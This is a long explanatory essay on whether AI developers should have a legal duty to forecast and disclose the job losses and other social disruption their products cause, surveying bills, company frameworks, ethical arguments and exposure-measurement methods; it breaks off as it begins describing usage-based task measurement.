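# Should AI Developers Have to Forecast and Disclose the Social Disruption Their Products Cause?

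## What a duty to forecast and disclose would require

A duty to forecast and disclose would require AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, to estimate the large social effects of their own products and publish the estimates. These effects, called societal disruption here, reach people who never used the product. They include lost jobs, falling wages, lost skills, and damage to schooling or public information, though most of the debate so far concerns jobs. Developers often make public predictions about how their systems will affect employment and society, but no general rule now requires them to publish what they know or expect.

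The best-known prediction came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He added that producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He was speaking of a moral duty. No law required him to give the interview, or required Anthropic to publish the reasoning behind the numbers or say later whether it still stood by them.

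Amodei's account has since shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounted in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people may expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he expected no noticeable rise from it over the following year. Readers can't tell from these statements which view Anthropic holds, or how the two men's views fit together.

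### The parts of the duty

A duty to forecast and disclose has to specify who owes it. The US bills that come closest mostly name employers. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner cited Amodei's forecast as a reason for their November 2025 bill, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), but the bill would require certain companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects their own workforces. A bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2026 also binds employers, the National Law Review reported. Employers know whom they dismissed and have some idea why, while developers can see what thousands of customers do with their models but usually cannot see what those customers then do with their staff. A duty on developers also needs a threshold that exempts small firms. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for AI safety rules has one that would cover Anthropic itself,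 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The duty would also need a trigger, which could be each model release or a fixed interval. Anthropic's safety proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), combines the two. A developer would publish a system card, which describes a model and its test results, with each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. A fixed interval is better suited to effects on work, because these build up as businesses adopt a model, often long after its release. But a report at release arrives while the developer can still change its plans.

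The same proposal shows how much a disclosure duty depends on which effects it covers. It lists four dangers: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI that automates its own research. Job loss is not among them, so a developer could comply in full and publish nothing about work. A broader list would be harder to comply with, because lost jobs are hard to count and there is no settled measure of lost skill or of harm to public information.

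The duty would also have to specify who receives the disclosure. A developer might report to a labour ministry in confidence, to a statistical agency that publishes totals, or directly to the public. Companies that sell shares must already describe what could hurt their shareholders, which is investor disclosure. No equivalent general rule requires public-impact disclosure, which covers what a company's products could do to everyone else.

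Finally, the law has to settle what happens when a developer's forecast is wrong. If it punishes error, developers will predict as little as possible, and vaguely. If it punishes only dishonesty, someone will need access to internal records to compare the published forecast with what the company believed at the time, because an honest forecast can fail and a dishonest one can come true by luck. Most drafters have avoided this problem by penalizing failure to report instead. According to CFO Dive, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would fine public companies and other entities up to $1 million per violation for failing to report AI's effects on their workforces, and would let private individuals sue to enforce the reporting.

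### From sharing data to acting on a forecast

A duty to forecast and disclose could require anything from a table of statistics to a commitment that changes the developer's business. The least demanding version would require usage data, meaning records of what people use the models for, broken down by task, occupation, place and time. A developer already has these records and needs only to aggregate them and remove personal details. Anthropic publishes some of this data in its Anthropic Economic Index. A Brookings proposal would combine such records from AI providers with statistical surveys in a "Generative AI Intensity Index" to track adoption by sector and region. Usage data can show that accountants use a chatbot for reconciliations, but not whether accounting firms hire fewer accountants as a result.

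A report of measured effects tries to close that gap by comparing use with outcomes. McCrory, for example, compared unemployment among workers whose jobs contain a large share of tasks that people use Claude to automate with unemployment among workers in less affected jobs. He found that the first group had not fared worse, but noted softer hiring of young workers in the most affected roles. Work like this needs outside data, a comparison group and a judgement about causes, and the judgement about causes is its weakest part. The research organisation GovAI counted six bills on AI and labour introduced in Congress in the year to mid-March 2026, and its *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

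A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, and attaches no probability to the outcome. Anthropic (2026) built its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, on three scenarios. In the mildest, unemployment stays near 5 percent, though workers change jobs faster than they can easily adapt. In the next, it reaches about 10 percent. In the most severe, the link between work and income starts to break. Scenarios help a government plan, but events cannot prove them wrong, and a company can publish an alarming one and a comforting one side by side without risking its reputation.

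A forecast, in the strict sense, gives the probability that something will happen by a given date, so that people can check it later. Amodei's 2025 statement does not qualify, because "could" is compatible with a probability of 5 percent or 80 percent, and the statement would not be false even if unemployment never came near 10 percent before the middle of 2030. To make it a forecast, he would have to give something like a 30 percent chance (an illustrative figure) that US unemployment exceeds 10 percent in at least one month before June 2030. Even then, a recession with other causes could push unemployment above 10 percent, so the forecast would have to specify how much of the rise AI must account for. One outcome is also weak evidence of whether 30 percent was the right probability. It takes a long series of forecasts to show whether events a company gives a 30 percent chance happen about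 three times in ten. McCrory's statement about the coming year comes closer to the standard, since it has a date and a direction, but it too lacks a probability.

The strongest demand is for action, which might mean that a developer has to delay a release, pay a tax or fund retraining once the expected harm passes some level. Action can also be triggered by measured disruption instead of a forecast. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposed cash support, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI exceeds set thresholds. Anthropic's framework also relies mainly on the measured unemployment rate to decide when policy should change. Under both plans, a government could respond to job losses without asking a developer to predict them, which is one reason to keep the duty to act separate from the duty to forecast. The other reason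 is that a developer has a motive to understate the expected harm if its forecast can delay its own product.

### Who has asked for what

*Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, by Katya Klinova and Stephanie Bell, made the most direct proposal for a mandate. It called for regulation that would require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs exist or have vanished because of them, and how many have become better or worse in pay and other respects. Regulators would then reward AI that complements workers and tax AI that cuts labour costs without much gain in productivity. Klinova and Bell expected these incentives, together with public pressure, to push companies to adopt targets for protecting good jobs, and so to anticipate the effects of products still in development. Companies would therefore forecast in order to meet their targets, while the legal duty would cover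 measured effects.

They preferred this route because they distrusted the usual remedies. They thought retraining could not keep up when technology displaces tasks faster than it creates new ones. Redistribution is difficult because much automation yields too little extra output to share, and they saw no politically feasible way to replace lost wages worldwide.

The idea grew out of work at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. Its agenda, *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), proposed that the industry adopt such targets "either voluntarily or with regulatory encouragement", and listed questions that need answers before the targets could work. The hard question is how to measure the effect on jobs. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposed comparing the labour demand an AI system creates with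 the labour demand it displaces, while allowing for the labour demand that productivity gains create elsewhere by making society richer. That allowance is economically sound but hard to measure. If a model makes insurance cheaper, for example, the jobs it supports may appear in restaurants, where neither the developer nor the insurer would think to look.

A Brookings commentary of August 2023 described a more modest tool, the Partnership's Job Impact Assessment. It lists signs that an AI system may help workers and signs that it may harm them, and does not offset the harms against the benefits, because they often fall on different communities. According to the commentary, effects on labour demand are difficult to predict, but that does not excuse anyone from asking who will gain and who will lose. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not settle whether the law should require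 a numerical answer.

After Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, objected that the filing treated job displacement and other harms only as possible risks to the company (*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, 2026). He suggested a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on harms to everyone else. It would cover what he called deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on AI, and report who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He saw a legal starting point in Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, since Delaware law already requires such companies to state periodically how they have served the people their conduct affects. His examples, such as a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, mostly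 concern harm that has already happened, so the statement would cover more kinds of effects but require little forecasting.

Anthropic has gone further than other developers in accepting legal requirements. Its June 2026 economic framework supports requiring AI labs and other firms, "including Anthropic", to report how customers deploy AI and how it affects workforces. But it would limit the reports to things people can observe directly, such as rates of AI use and worker productivity, and it says the company cannot forecast with confidence where AI capabilities will be even a few years from now. Although Anthropic's chief executive has given a five-year range for unemployment, the company does not recommend that the law require such a forecast. If unemployment reached about 10 percent and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would go further and support rules and incentives to manage the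 pace of displacement, but only if they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the rest.

OpenAI has backed voluntary reporting on jobs. In April 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced a bill that would let companies voluntarily send aggregated usage data to the Department of Labor, including up to two years of past data. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the supporters. It quotes Chan Park, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, as saying that the bill would help ground policy in evidence rather than speculation. OpenAI does support some mandates. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for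 mandatory safety requirements and clear rules for reporting incidents, but not for mandatory reporting on jobs.

Economists have meanwhile called for action without settling on any of these instruments. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the four-sentence statement, which warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and of large-scale job displacement. It urges leaders to understand the economics of AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it. Signatories ranged from Paul Krugman to Tyler Cowen, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed this breadth to the statement's "tight and vague"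 wording. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The statement shows wide concern among experts, but it cannot count as support for a duty to forecast or even a duty to share data, because it mentions neither.

### The case against a mandate

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, rejected the statement and explained why on a Cato Institute podcast. He argued that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He said the signatories had done none of this and wanted to steer AI even though they admitted they did not understand what it would do. The printing press, the steam engine and the tractor all cost some people their jobs, he said, and those people found other things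 to do. With US unemployment at about 4 percent, he saw no emergency, and he thought governments could respond to problems as they happened.

He also doubted that developers would make good forecasters. People who are good at training neural networks, he said, may know where AI is heading over the next six months to a year, but they have no special expertise in labour markets. They cannot tell whether a repair shop that tries an AI assistant for bookings will dismiss staff or expand. They also have reason to exaggerate AI's power, because that attracts investors, and to welcome regulation, because it keeps out competitors who might copy models that cost billions to build.

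Cochrane was arguing against government steering and prior approval of models, but his arguments also count heavily against compulsory forecasts. If nobody can know the effects, and the developer lacks expertise and has a stake in the answer, requiring a forecast by law will produce a poor one that carries official authority. His arguments count much less against requiring developers to disclose usage data, which takes no foresight. His advice to wait and respond in real time depends on timely evidence, some of which developers hold.

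In *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, David Kertai (2025) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to reporting itself. He was responding to the Hawley–Warner bill, which binds employers, but much of his argument would also apply to a developer's report of measured effects. He argued that a company that replaces its support agents with chatbots can report what happened, but most companies use AI as one part of a larger workflow and cannot tell which departures it caused, so their reports would be inconsistent and of little use. He added that federal surveys already track hiring and layoffs, and that because no firm wants to appear on a public list of AI layoffs, some would delay adopting AI to avoid bad publicity. *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the related complaint that the phrase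 "impact assessment" presumes that the thing assessed does harm.

To keep governments informed, Kertai proposed that the Census Bureau add precise definitions of AI to its existing business surveys, and that researchers track how the technology changes task times, error rates and the content of jobs. His objection was to making companies assign blame for lost jobs, which a duty confined to usage data would not do.

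## Arguments that developers owe the public a warning, and the objections

Kertai's objections concern whether a reporting rule would work. They don't address whether developers owe the public a warning, with or without a law. Amodei thinks they do. He told Axios in 2025 that "the first step is warn", and that workers would already be a little better off if someone managed to warn them. He offered little argument for the duty. Of the several arguments available, some support publishing what a developer already knows, some support making forecasts, and some are really arguments for taxes or compensation.

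### Why a developer might owe a warning

The simplest argument is that anyone who knowingly creates a serious risk for other people must warn them. Developers are knowingly creating a risk that many people will lose their jobs, so developers must warn the public. A firm that stores explosives beside a housing estate owes its neighbours a warning, and product liability law holds manufacturers to a similar rule. But the first premise is too broad, because ordinary competition also puts livelihoods at risk. A supermarket that opens on the edge of a town may ruin the grocers in the centre, and few people would say it wronged them by failing to forecast their closure. Defenders of the argument must show that job loss from AI differs from the effects of ordinary competition in more than scale.

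In *Technology and Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects stayed close to the person acting. Modern technology had opened a realm of collective action in which "doer, deed, and effect" were no longer the same, and its enormous power created responsibilities that earlier moralists had no reason to consider. One of these is a duty to seek knowledge adequate to the causal power of what we do. The effects of a technology that enters most office jobs within a few years are harder to guess than the effects of a supermarket on a grocer's trade, so whoever releases it should at least have tried to find out what they will be. Jonas's leading example was damage to nature, however, and losing a job is usually less final than losing a species. His argument also supports only a duty to study the consequences, and a further argument is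 needed to show that developers must publish the results.

That further argument rests on developers knowing things that others do not. Someone who has information that other people need for important decisions, and who can easily share it, should do so. Developers test models before release and keep records of how customers use the current ones. Even Cochrane granted them some foresight about the technology itself. The premises are plausible, and they imply a duty of candour, which goes beyond honesty because it requires a company to volunteer what it knows when it could honestly say nothing.

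Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. The company says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete, but one official complained that it was "hiding the ball". The incidents did not concern jobs, but a developer that learned something important about jobs would be equally free to choose when to disclose it.

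Still, this argument applies only to what the developer knows, and developers usually don't know their customers' staffing decisions. It therefore supports disclosing capabilities and usage data much better than it supports forecasting unemployment.

Another argument, based on fairness, is that developers profit from models that harm other people, and that those who profit by harming others owe them something. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that the gains from generative AI go mostly to a few firms and their investors. As evidence of the harm, they cite a study of online freelance work by Demirci and colleagues. After ChatGPT launched, weekly postings for jobs that are easy to automate, such as writing and app development, fell by 21 percent compared with postings for more manual work.

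The premise about profit leaves out customers, who gain from cheaper services. A bigger difficulty is that if fairness creates a duty here, it is mainly a duty to pay, and a warning transfers no money. A freelance writer who had learned in 2022 that a fifth of her market would disappear could have looked for other work sooner, but she would still have lost the income. Hazra and colleagues therefore recommend support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work trains the models. Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he admitted was against his own economic interest.

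The argument from consent has a similar problem. It seems wrong to impose large risks on people without their agreement, and people whose work changes never agreed to the change, so developers owe them at least notice. But giving people notice does not secure their agreement, and no economy could function if everyone affected by a new technology could veto it. The argument is more convincing when applied to citizens collectively. Voters and legislatures can permit, tax or slow a technology, but they cannot use that power well while only a handful of companies have the relevant facts. This version of the argument favours publication over a confidential report to a ministry.

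Amodei's own case for requiring developers to warn the public rests on results. Early warning gives workers time to retrain and governments time to prepare, prepared people suffer less, and giving the warning is only a small burden. These are empirical claims, and the history of trade gives some reason to doubt them. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, compares AI with globalisation, which he says put more than 3.7 million Americans out of work between 2001 and 2018. Galesburg, Illinois, lost a Maytag appliance factory in the early 2000s, and its median household income fell by 27 percent between 1999 and 2013. Frazier blames leaders who promised broad gains, yet he also calls the pain "fairly predictable". If people could see the losses coming, a shortage of forecasts was not the main problem. Support for displaced workers varied from place to place, and retraining programmes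 had a spotty record. A warning helps much more when a government has a programme ready to expand or a worker has somewhere else to go.

### Employers, competitors and the state

One objection is that developers do not dismiss anyone else's staff, and that an employer who replaces a bookkeeper with software decides freely and bears the responsibility. Employers do make varied decisions. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied the kind of work. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee when the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context than when the tasks were standardised. The same software could therefore eliminate a job in one office but not in another.

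But the experiment also weakens the objection. Another person's choice relieves a developer of responsibility mainly when the developer could not foresee it, and these choices follow a pattern that developers can foresee. Managers in the survey expected AI to reduce their hiring over the following two years, especially at entry level, and developers can learn this as easily as economists can. A drug company has to warn of side effects even though a doctor writes the prescription. Employers should account for their own cuts, and developers should explain what their models can do and where customers use them in place of workers.

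Masiello (2023), in *Missing AI Leadership on Labor Policy*, added that workers will blame developers no matter who makes the job cuts. An airline's customer support agent training the AI that will do his job may turn against the software's maker as well as the airline. This gives developers a self-interested reason to warn the public early, though it does not settle who is responsible.

A harder problem is that several companies sell models that do much the same work. If one of them had never released its model, customers would have bought another, and about as many people would have lost their jobs. No single developer, then, seems to have an effect of its own to forecast. Jonas's discussion of collective action describes this situation well, but it does not specify what any one company should do.

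*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a related problem among employers. Each firm chooses what share of its workforce to replace with AI. Replaced workers spend less, which hurts every firm, so the firm that replaced them bears only part of the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten equal firms, and replacing one worker saves a firm $20,000 but reduces profits across all ten by $50,000, spread evenly. The firm saves $20,000 and loses $5,000, so it replaces the worker. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $50,000.

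In the model, automating is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement would hold. The remedy is a tax equal to the loss that each automated task imposes on others. A public forecast would not change what these firms do, because they would keep automating even if they knew exactly where it led. This seriously limits what warnings can achieve, at least where competition rather than ignorance drives the harm.

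The objection that disruption has many contributors counts only against requiring each company to estimate the jobs lost to its own product. Every developer could still contribute to a forecast about the whole class of models. Masiello proposed something similar, either a joint industry report on where existing policy would fall short or an independent commission on labour and tax policy. But companies that have to agree on the text of a joint report can hide their disagreements. The objection is also weaker when one product arrives well ahead of its rivals. The fall in freelance postings followed the launch of ChatGPT, when customers had few similar products to turn to.

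Cochrane's complaint that nobody knows what AI will do becomes a moral objection when combined with the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If forecasts in this field are as unreliable as sceptics believe, developers can't have a duty to forecast correctly, but they can still have a duty to make a competent attempt. The Brookings commentary on job impacts made a version of this reply. Jonas went further, arguing that because the power to act had outgrown the ability to predict, recognising one's ignorance is part of the duty to know. For a developer, that would mean publishing a wide range, explaining why it is wide, and naming the effects it has not studied. But a company could claim not to know something it might have learned with a few months' research, so anyone judging the forecast would have to ask what the company had done to find out.

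Other critics accept that society needs forecasts but think the state should produce them. Frazier wants Congress to fund detailed, long-term studies of AI in workplaces, and suggests that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produces employment figures, lead them. This is a good proposal because a public agency can combine information from every developer with employment records, and does not sell AI. But unreleased models and usage records belong to the companies, and the agency cannot study them without access.

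Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Axios reported that US officials said little about job losses because they worried about losing ground to China or frightening workers. Frazier noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, did not include job loss in its 2024 list of twelve risks of generative AI. A statistical agency that was independent of ministers and had a legal right to developers' data would address most of these worries. The objection that forecasting is the state's job is therefore a strong argument against making developers forecast, but it strengthens the case for making them share data.

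### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the argument depends on when a warning comes. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a dilemma in controlling new technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time a technology's effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

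AI at work fits this description. Before release, a developer can delay a model, limit its uses or change its price, but does not know which firms will adopt it or what they will do with their staff. There may be good statistics some years later, but by then firms may have closed their graduate programmes. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI takes over the tasks on which juniors used to learn. If a firm stops hiring trainees in 2027 and learns in 2035 that it needed them, it will have missed eight years of training them.

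Supporters of a duty to forecast argue that developers should publish even a rough forecast at release, while it is still easy to change course. Opponents reply that forecasts are least reliable at that point. The Collingridge dilemma supports both arguments. Which side should prevail in a given case depends on how hard it would be to undo the response. A rough forecast can justify collecting more data or drafting an unemployment programme, since little is lost if the forecast is wrong, but it is a poor basis for blocking a model. Collingridge likewise preferred making decisions that people could correct later to trying to predict better.

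### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Even an honest, well-founded warning might do harm. A bank can fail because depositors believe a rumour that it will, and a forecast of job losses could likewise come true if employers responded to it by freezing recruitment.

Because of this feedback, a record of accurate forecasts cannot show that the forecasts were harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of mass layoffs within two years is 15 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every 10 points of published probability add 5 points to the real one. A developer that publishes 15 percent raises the chance to 22.5 percent, so its forecast is now too low. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 30 percent, because 15 plus half of 30 is 30. A developer that published 30 percent would be right, but it would also have doubled the risk.

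The actual strength of the feedback is less clear. Some companies do cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma (2026) explains in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that some firms began layoffs before they invested in AI, to free up capital for it. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), 80 percent of the companies that had piloted AI or autonomous technology reported workforce reductions, and they cut jobs whether or not the technology was paying off.

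In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, reported by Tom's Hardware, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI and automation to bring at least some job cuts within two years. Only 32 percent of executives thought their organisations were good at combining people with AI. The payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion".

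These figures describe cuts that companies made before AI had delivered results, but they do not show that developers' forecasts caused the cuts. Executives also listen to consultants, salespeople and one another, and some may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The layoffs attributed to AI are also modest so far. Employers attributed about 55,000 US layoffs to AI in 2025, or 4.5 percent of all job losses that year, according to figures from the research firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by Fortune (2026). *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that companies on balance expected AI to reduce employment only slightly in the near term.

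Cutting jobs early does not seem to benefit companies much either. Block's share price jumped, but Ma found that the average market reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero. Employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor became much more negative after layoff announcements. Firms whose workers felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive, but this is a correlation, and struggling firms may simply have unhappier staff.

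A German experiment tested more directly whether alarming information makes employers cut jobs. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked 1,736 tax advisory firms between November 2024 and April 2025 what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. The federal employment agency's research institute put the share at 100 percent for tax clerks, and 99.3 percent of respondents guessed lower. Randomly chosen firms then saw the institute's estimates beside their own guesses, while a control group saw only its own guesses. Firms that saw all four estimates raised their guesses by an average of 13.1 percentage points for tax clerks and 9.1 for tax advisers.

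The firms took the information seriously, but the experiment found no evidence that they changed their plans to hire or dismiss people. A check against Germany's largest collection of job advertisements also found no change in the vacancies they posted. The firms became more likely to plan staff training, and they expected higher revenue and profits with almost no increase in wages.

This is the best evidence against the fear that warnings cause layoffs, though it covers a narrow case. The median firm had nine employees, and junior tax staff had been hard to find in Germany for years, which gave owners good reason to keep them. The information came from a public institute and described exposure, meaning the share of tasks that a machine could do. A large listed company might react differently if the firm that builds the technology forecast mass layoffs. Among firms that already used AI regularly,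 Brüll and colleagues found that the information reduced plans both to dismiss staff and to hire them. Those plans would make existing staff safer but leave fewer openings for applicants.

Financial markets can react within a day. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI had displaced so many white-collar workers that unemployment had reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index had fallen 38 percent (Lichtenberg 2026). In the preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. IBM lost 13 percent, and the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 percent (Small 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*).

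Commentators disagreed about what caused the selling. DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason. Another column, in TheStreet, noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming news about President Trump's tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the essay may have "partly caused" the dip. Nobody can separate the two causes with confidence, but many of the companies Citrini had named fell hard, and tariffs are an unlikely reason to sell software firms.

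A fall in share prices is much less serious than the mass unemployment described in the memo, and the market maker Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. But if a small firm with no inside knowledge can help set off such a fall with a memo labelled as fiction, a leading developer's legally required forecast could do the same, even with caveats. Publishing on a date fixed in advance, as statistical agencies do with employment figures, would at least make the timing predictable.

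### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A warning can also prove wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books), and he thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. If a forecast leads Congress to fund wage insurance in time, or clerks to learn other work before they lose their jobs, the harm it describes may never happen. The German tax firms that planned more training took a small step toward preventing such harm.

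Some forecasts do damage even though they prevent what they predict. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI has since spread through nearly every part of radiology, yet radiologists are in short supply, and Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, The Decoder reported. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says such warnings scared people away from the profession. "It did harm," he said, as quoted in Burleigh's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's advice to workers scared of AI* (2026). He has raised the same worry about graduates who hear that software engineering has no future, according to Fortune (2026).

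Huang's explanation is plausible, because medical training takes many years and a student who chooses another field rarely comes back. But he sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an interest in calming people, and he gave no figures for how many students turned away. He also said the number of radiologists has grown because AI lets hospitals see more patients, so they need more doctors. That extra demand could explain the shortage even if Hinton's forecast deterred no students. A forecast that gave a probability and distinguished reading scans from the rest of a radiologist's work might also have frightened fewer students.

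Forecasts that change behaviour are hard to score. If a developer predicts 10 percent unemployment, the government acts, and unemployment stays at 5 percent, observers cannot easily tell whether the forecast was mistaken or useful. The developer can reduce this problem by making the forecast conditional, for example by giving the chance of 10 percent unemployment if current policy continues. Observers then score the forecast only if policy stays the same. However, a company could abuse this by attaching so many conditions that none of its forecasts ever counted.

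A warning can prevent harm only if someone acts on it, and Washington's response in 2026 was mixed. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that one House Democrat called for Congress to "act with urgency" in September, after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. A few days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence.

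By late October, Curi found lawmakers and White House advisers openly irritated. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said AI leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell the public on the technology's value. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei complaining of his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers particularly disliked hearing executives promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, concluded instead that the public cannot trust billionaires to make decisions about its safety.

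Much of this irritation was about talk of catastrophe and machine sentience, so it is weak evidence of how Congress would receive a sober forecast of job losses. Still, it suggests that an executive who volunteers a warning loses goodwill and may not be believed. A legal duty could reduce both problems, because critics would find it harder to treat a warning as publicity if every large developer had to issue one.

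## How developers measure and project the effects of their products

A legal duty to forecast would have to build on methods developers already use. Their economists divide jobs into tasks, estimate which tasks AI could speed up, count how often people use AI for those tasks, and sometimes feed the results into a model of the whole economy. Nearly all start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists almost 20,000 tasks across about a thousand occupations. One task listed for gambling cage workers, for example, is cashing cheques for patrons.

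### Exposure scores

OpenAI published the most influential ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Each rating is a judgment of whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. A task got an E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, an E2 if the model would need extra software built around it, and an E0 if neither would be enough. The researchers rated some tasks, contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models rated others, and GPT-4 produced a separate set of ratings.

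An occupation's exposure is then

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with each rating. E2 tasks count half because somebody has to invest in the software before anyone saves time. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

An imaginary payroll clerk, with invented ratings, has four core tasks weighted 2 each and two supplemental tasks weighted 1 each, for a total weight of 10. Of her core tasks, answering written questions about pay is E1, entering hours and checking timesheets are both E2, and settling disputes in person is E0. Of her supplemental tasks, summarising new tax rules is E1 and filing paper records is E0. E1 tasks make up 3 of the 10 and E2 tasks make up 4, so her exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if E2 tasks did not count and 0.7 if they counted in full. The half weight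 is a judgement, and Eloundou and colleagues reported all three versions.

Payroll clerks would score 0.5 whether employers dismissed half of them or had each one handle payroll for more employees. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks in which AI would help workers from tasks in which it would replace them, and they gave no dates for either effect. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed.

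The ratings were also rough. They classed barbers as fairly exposed, for example, and on the half-weight measure, people and GPT-4 agreed only about 66 percent of the time. The human raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the jobs they were judging.

These scores describe the models of early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, although economists still build on them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities checked the scores against a survey that asked a representative sample of US workers which tasks they used AI for. Depending on which score they used, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations. Clerical jobs like the payroll clerk's tended to have high scores but comparatively little AI use,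 perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules.

### From conversations to tasks

With usage data, developers can count what people ask AI to do rather than guess what it could do. Anthropic's Economic Index began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which sorted a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from December 2024 and January 2025.

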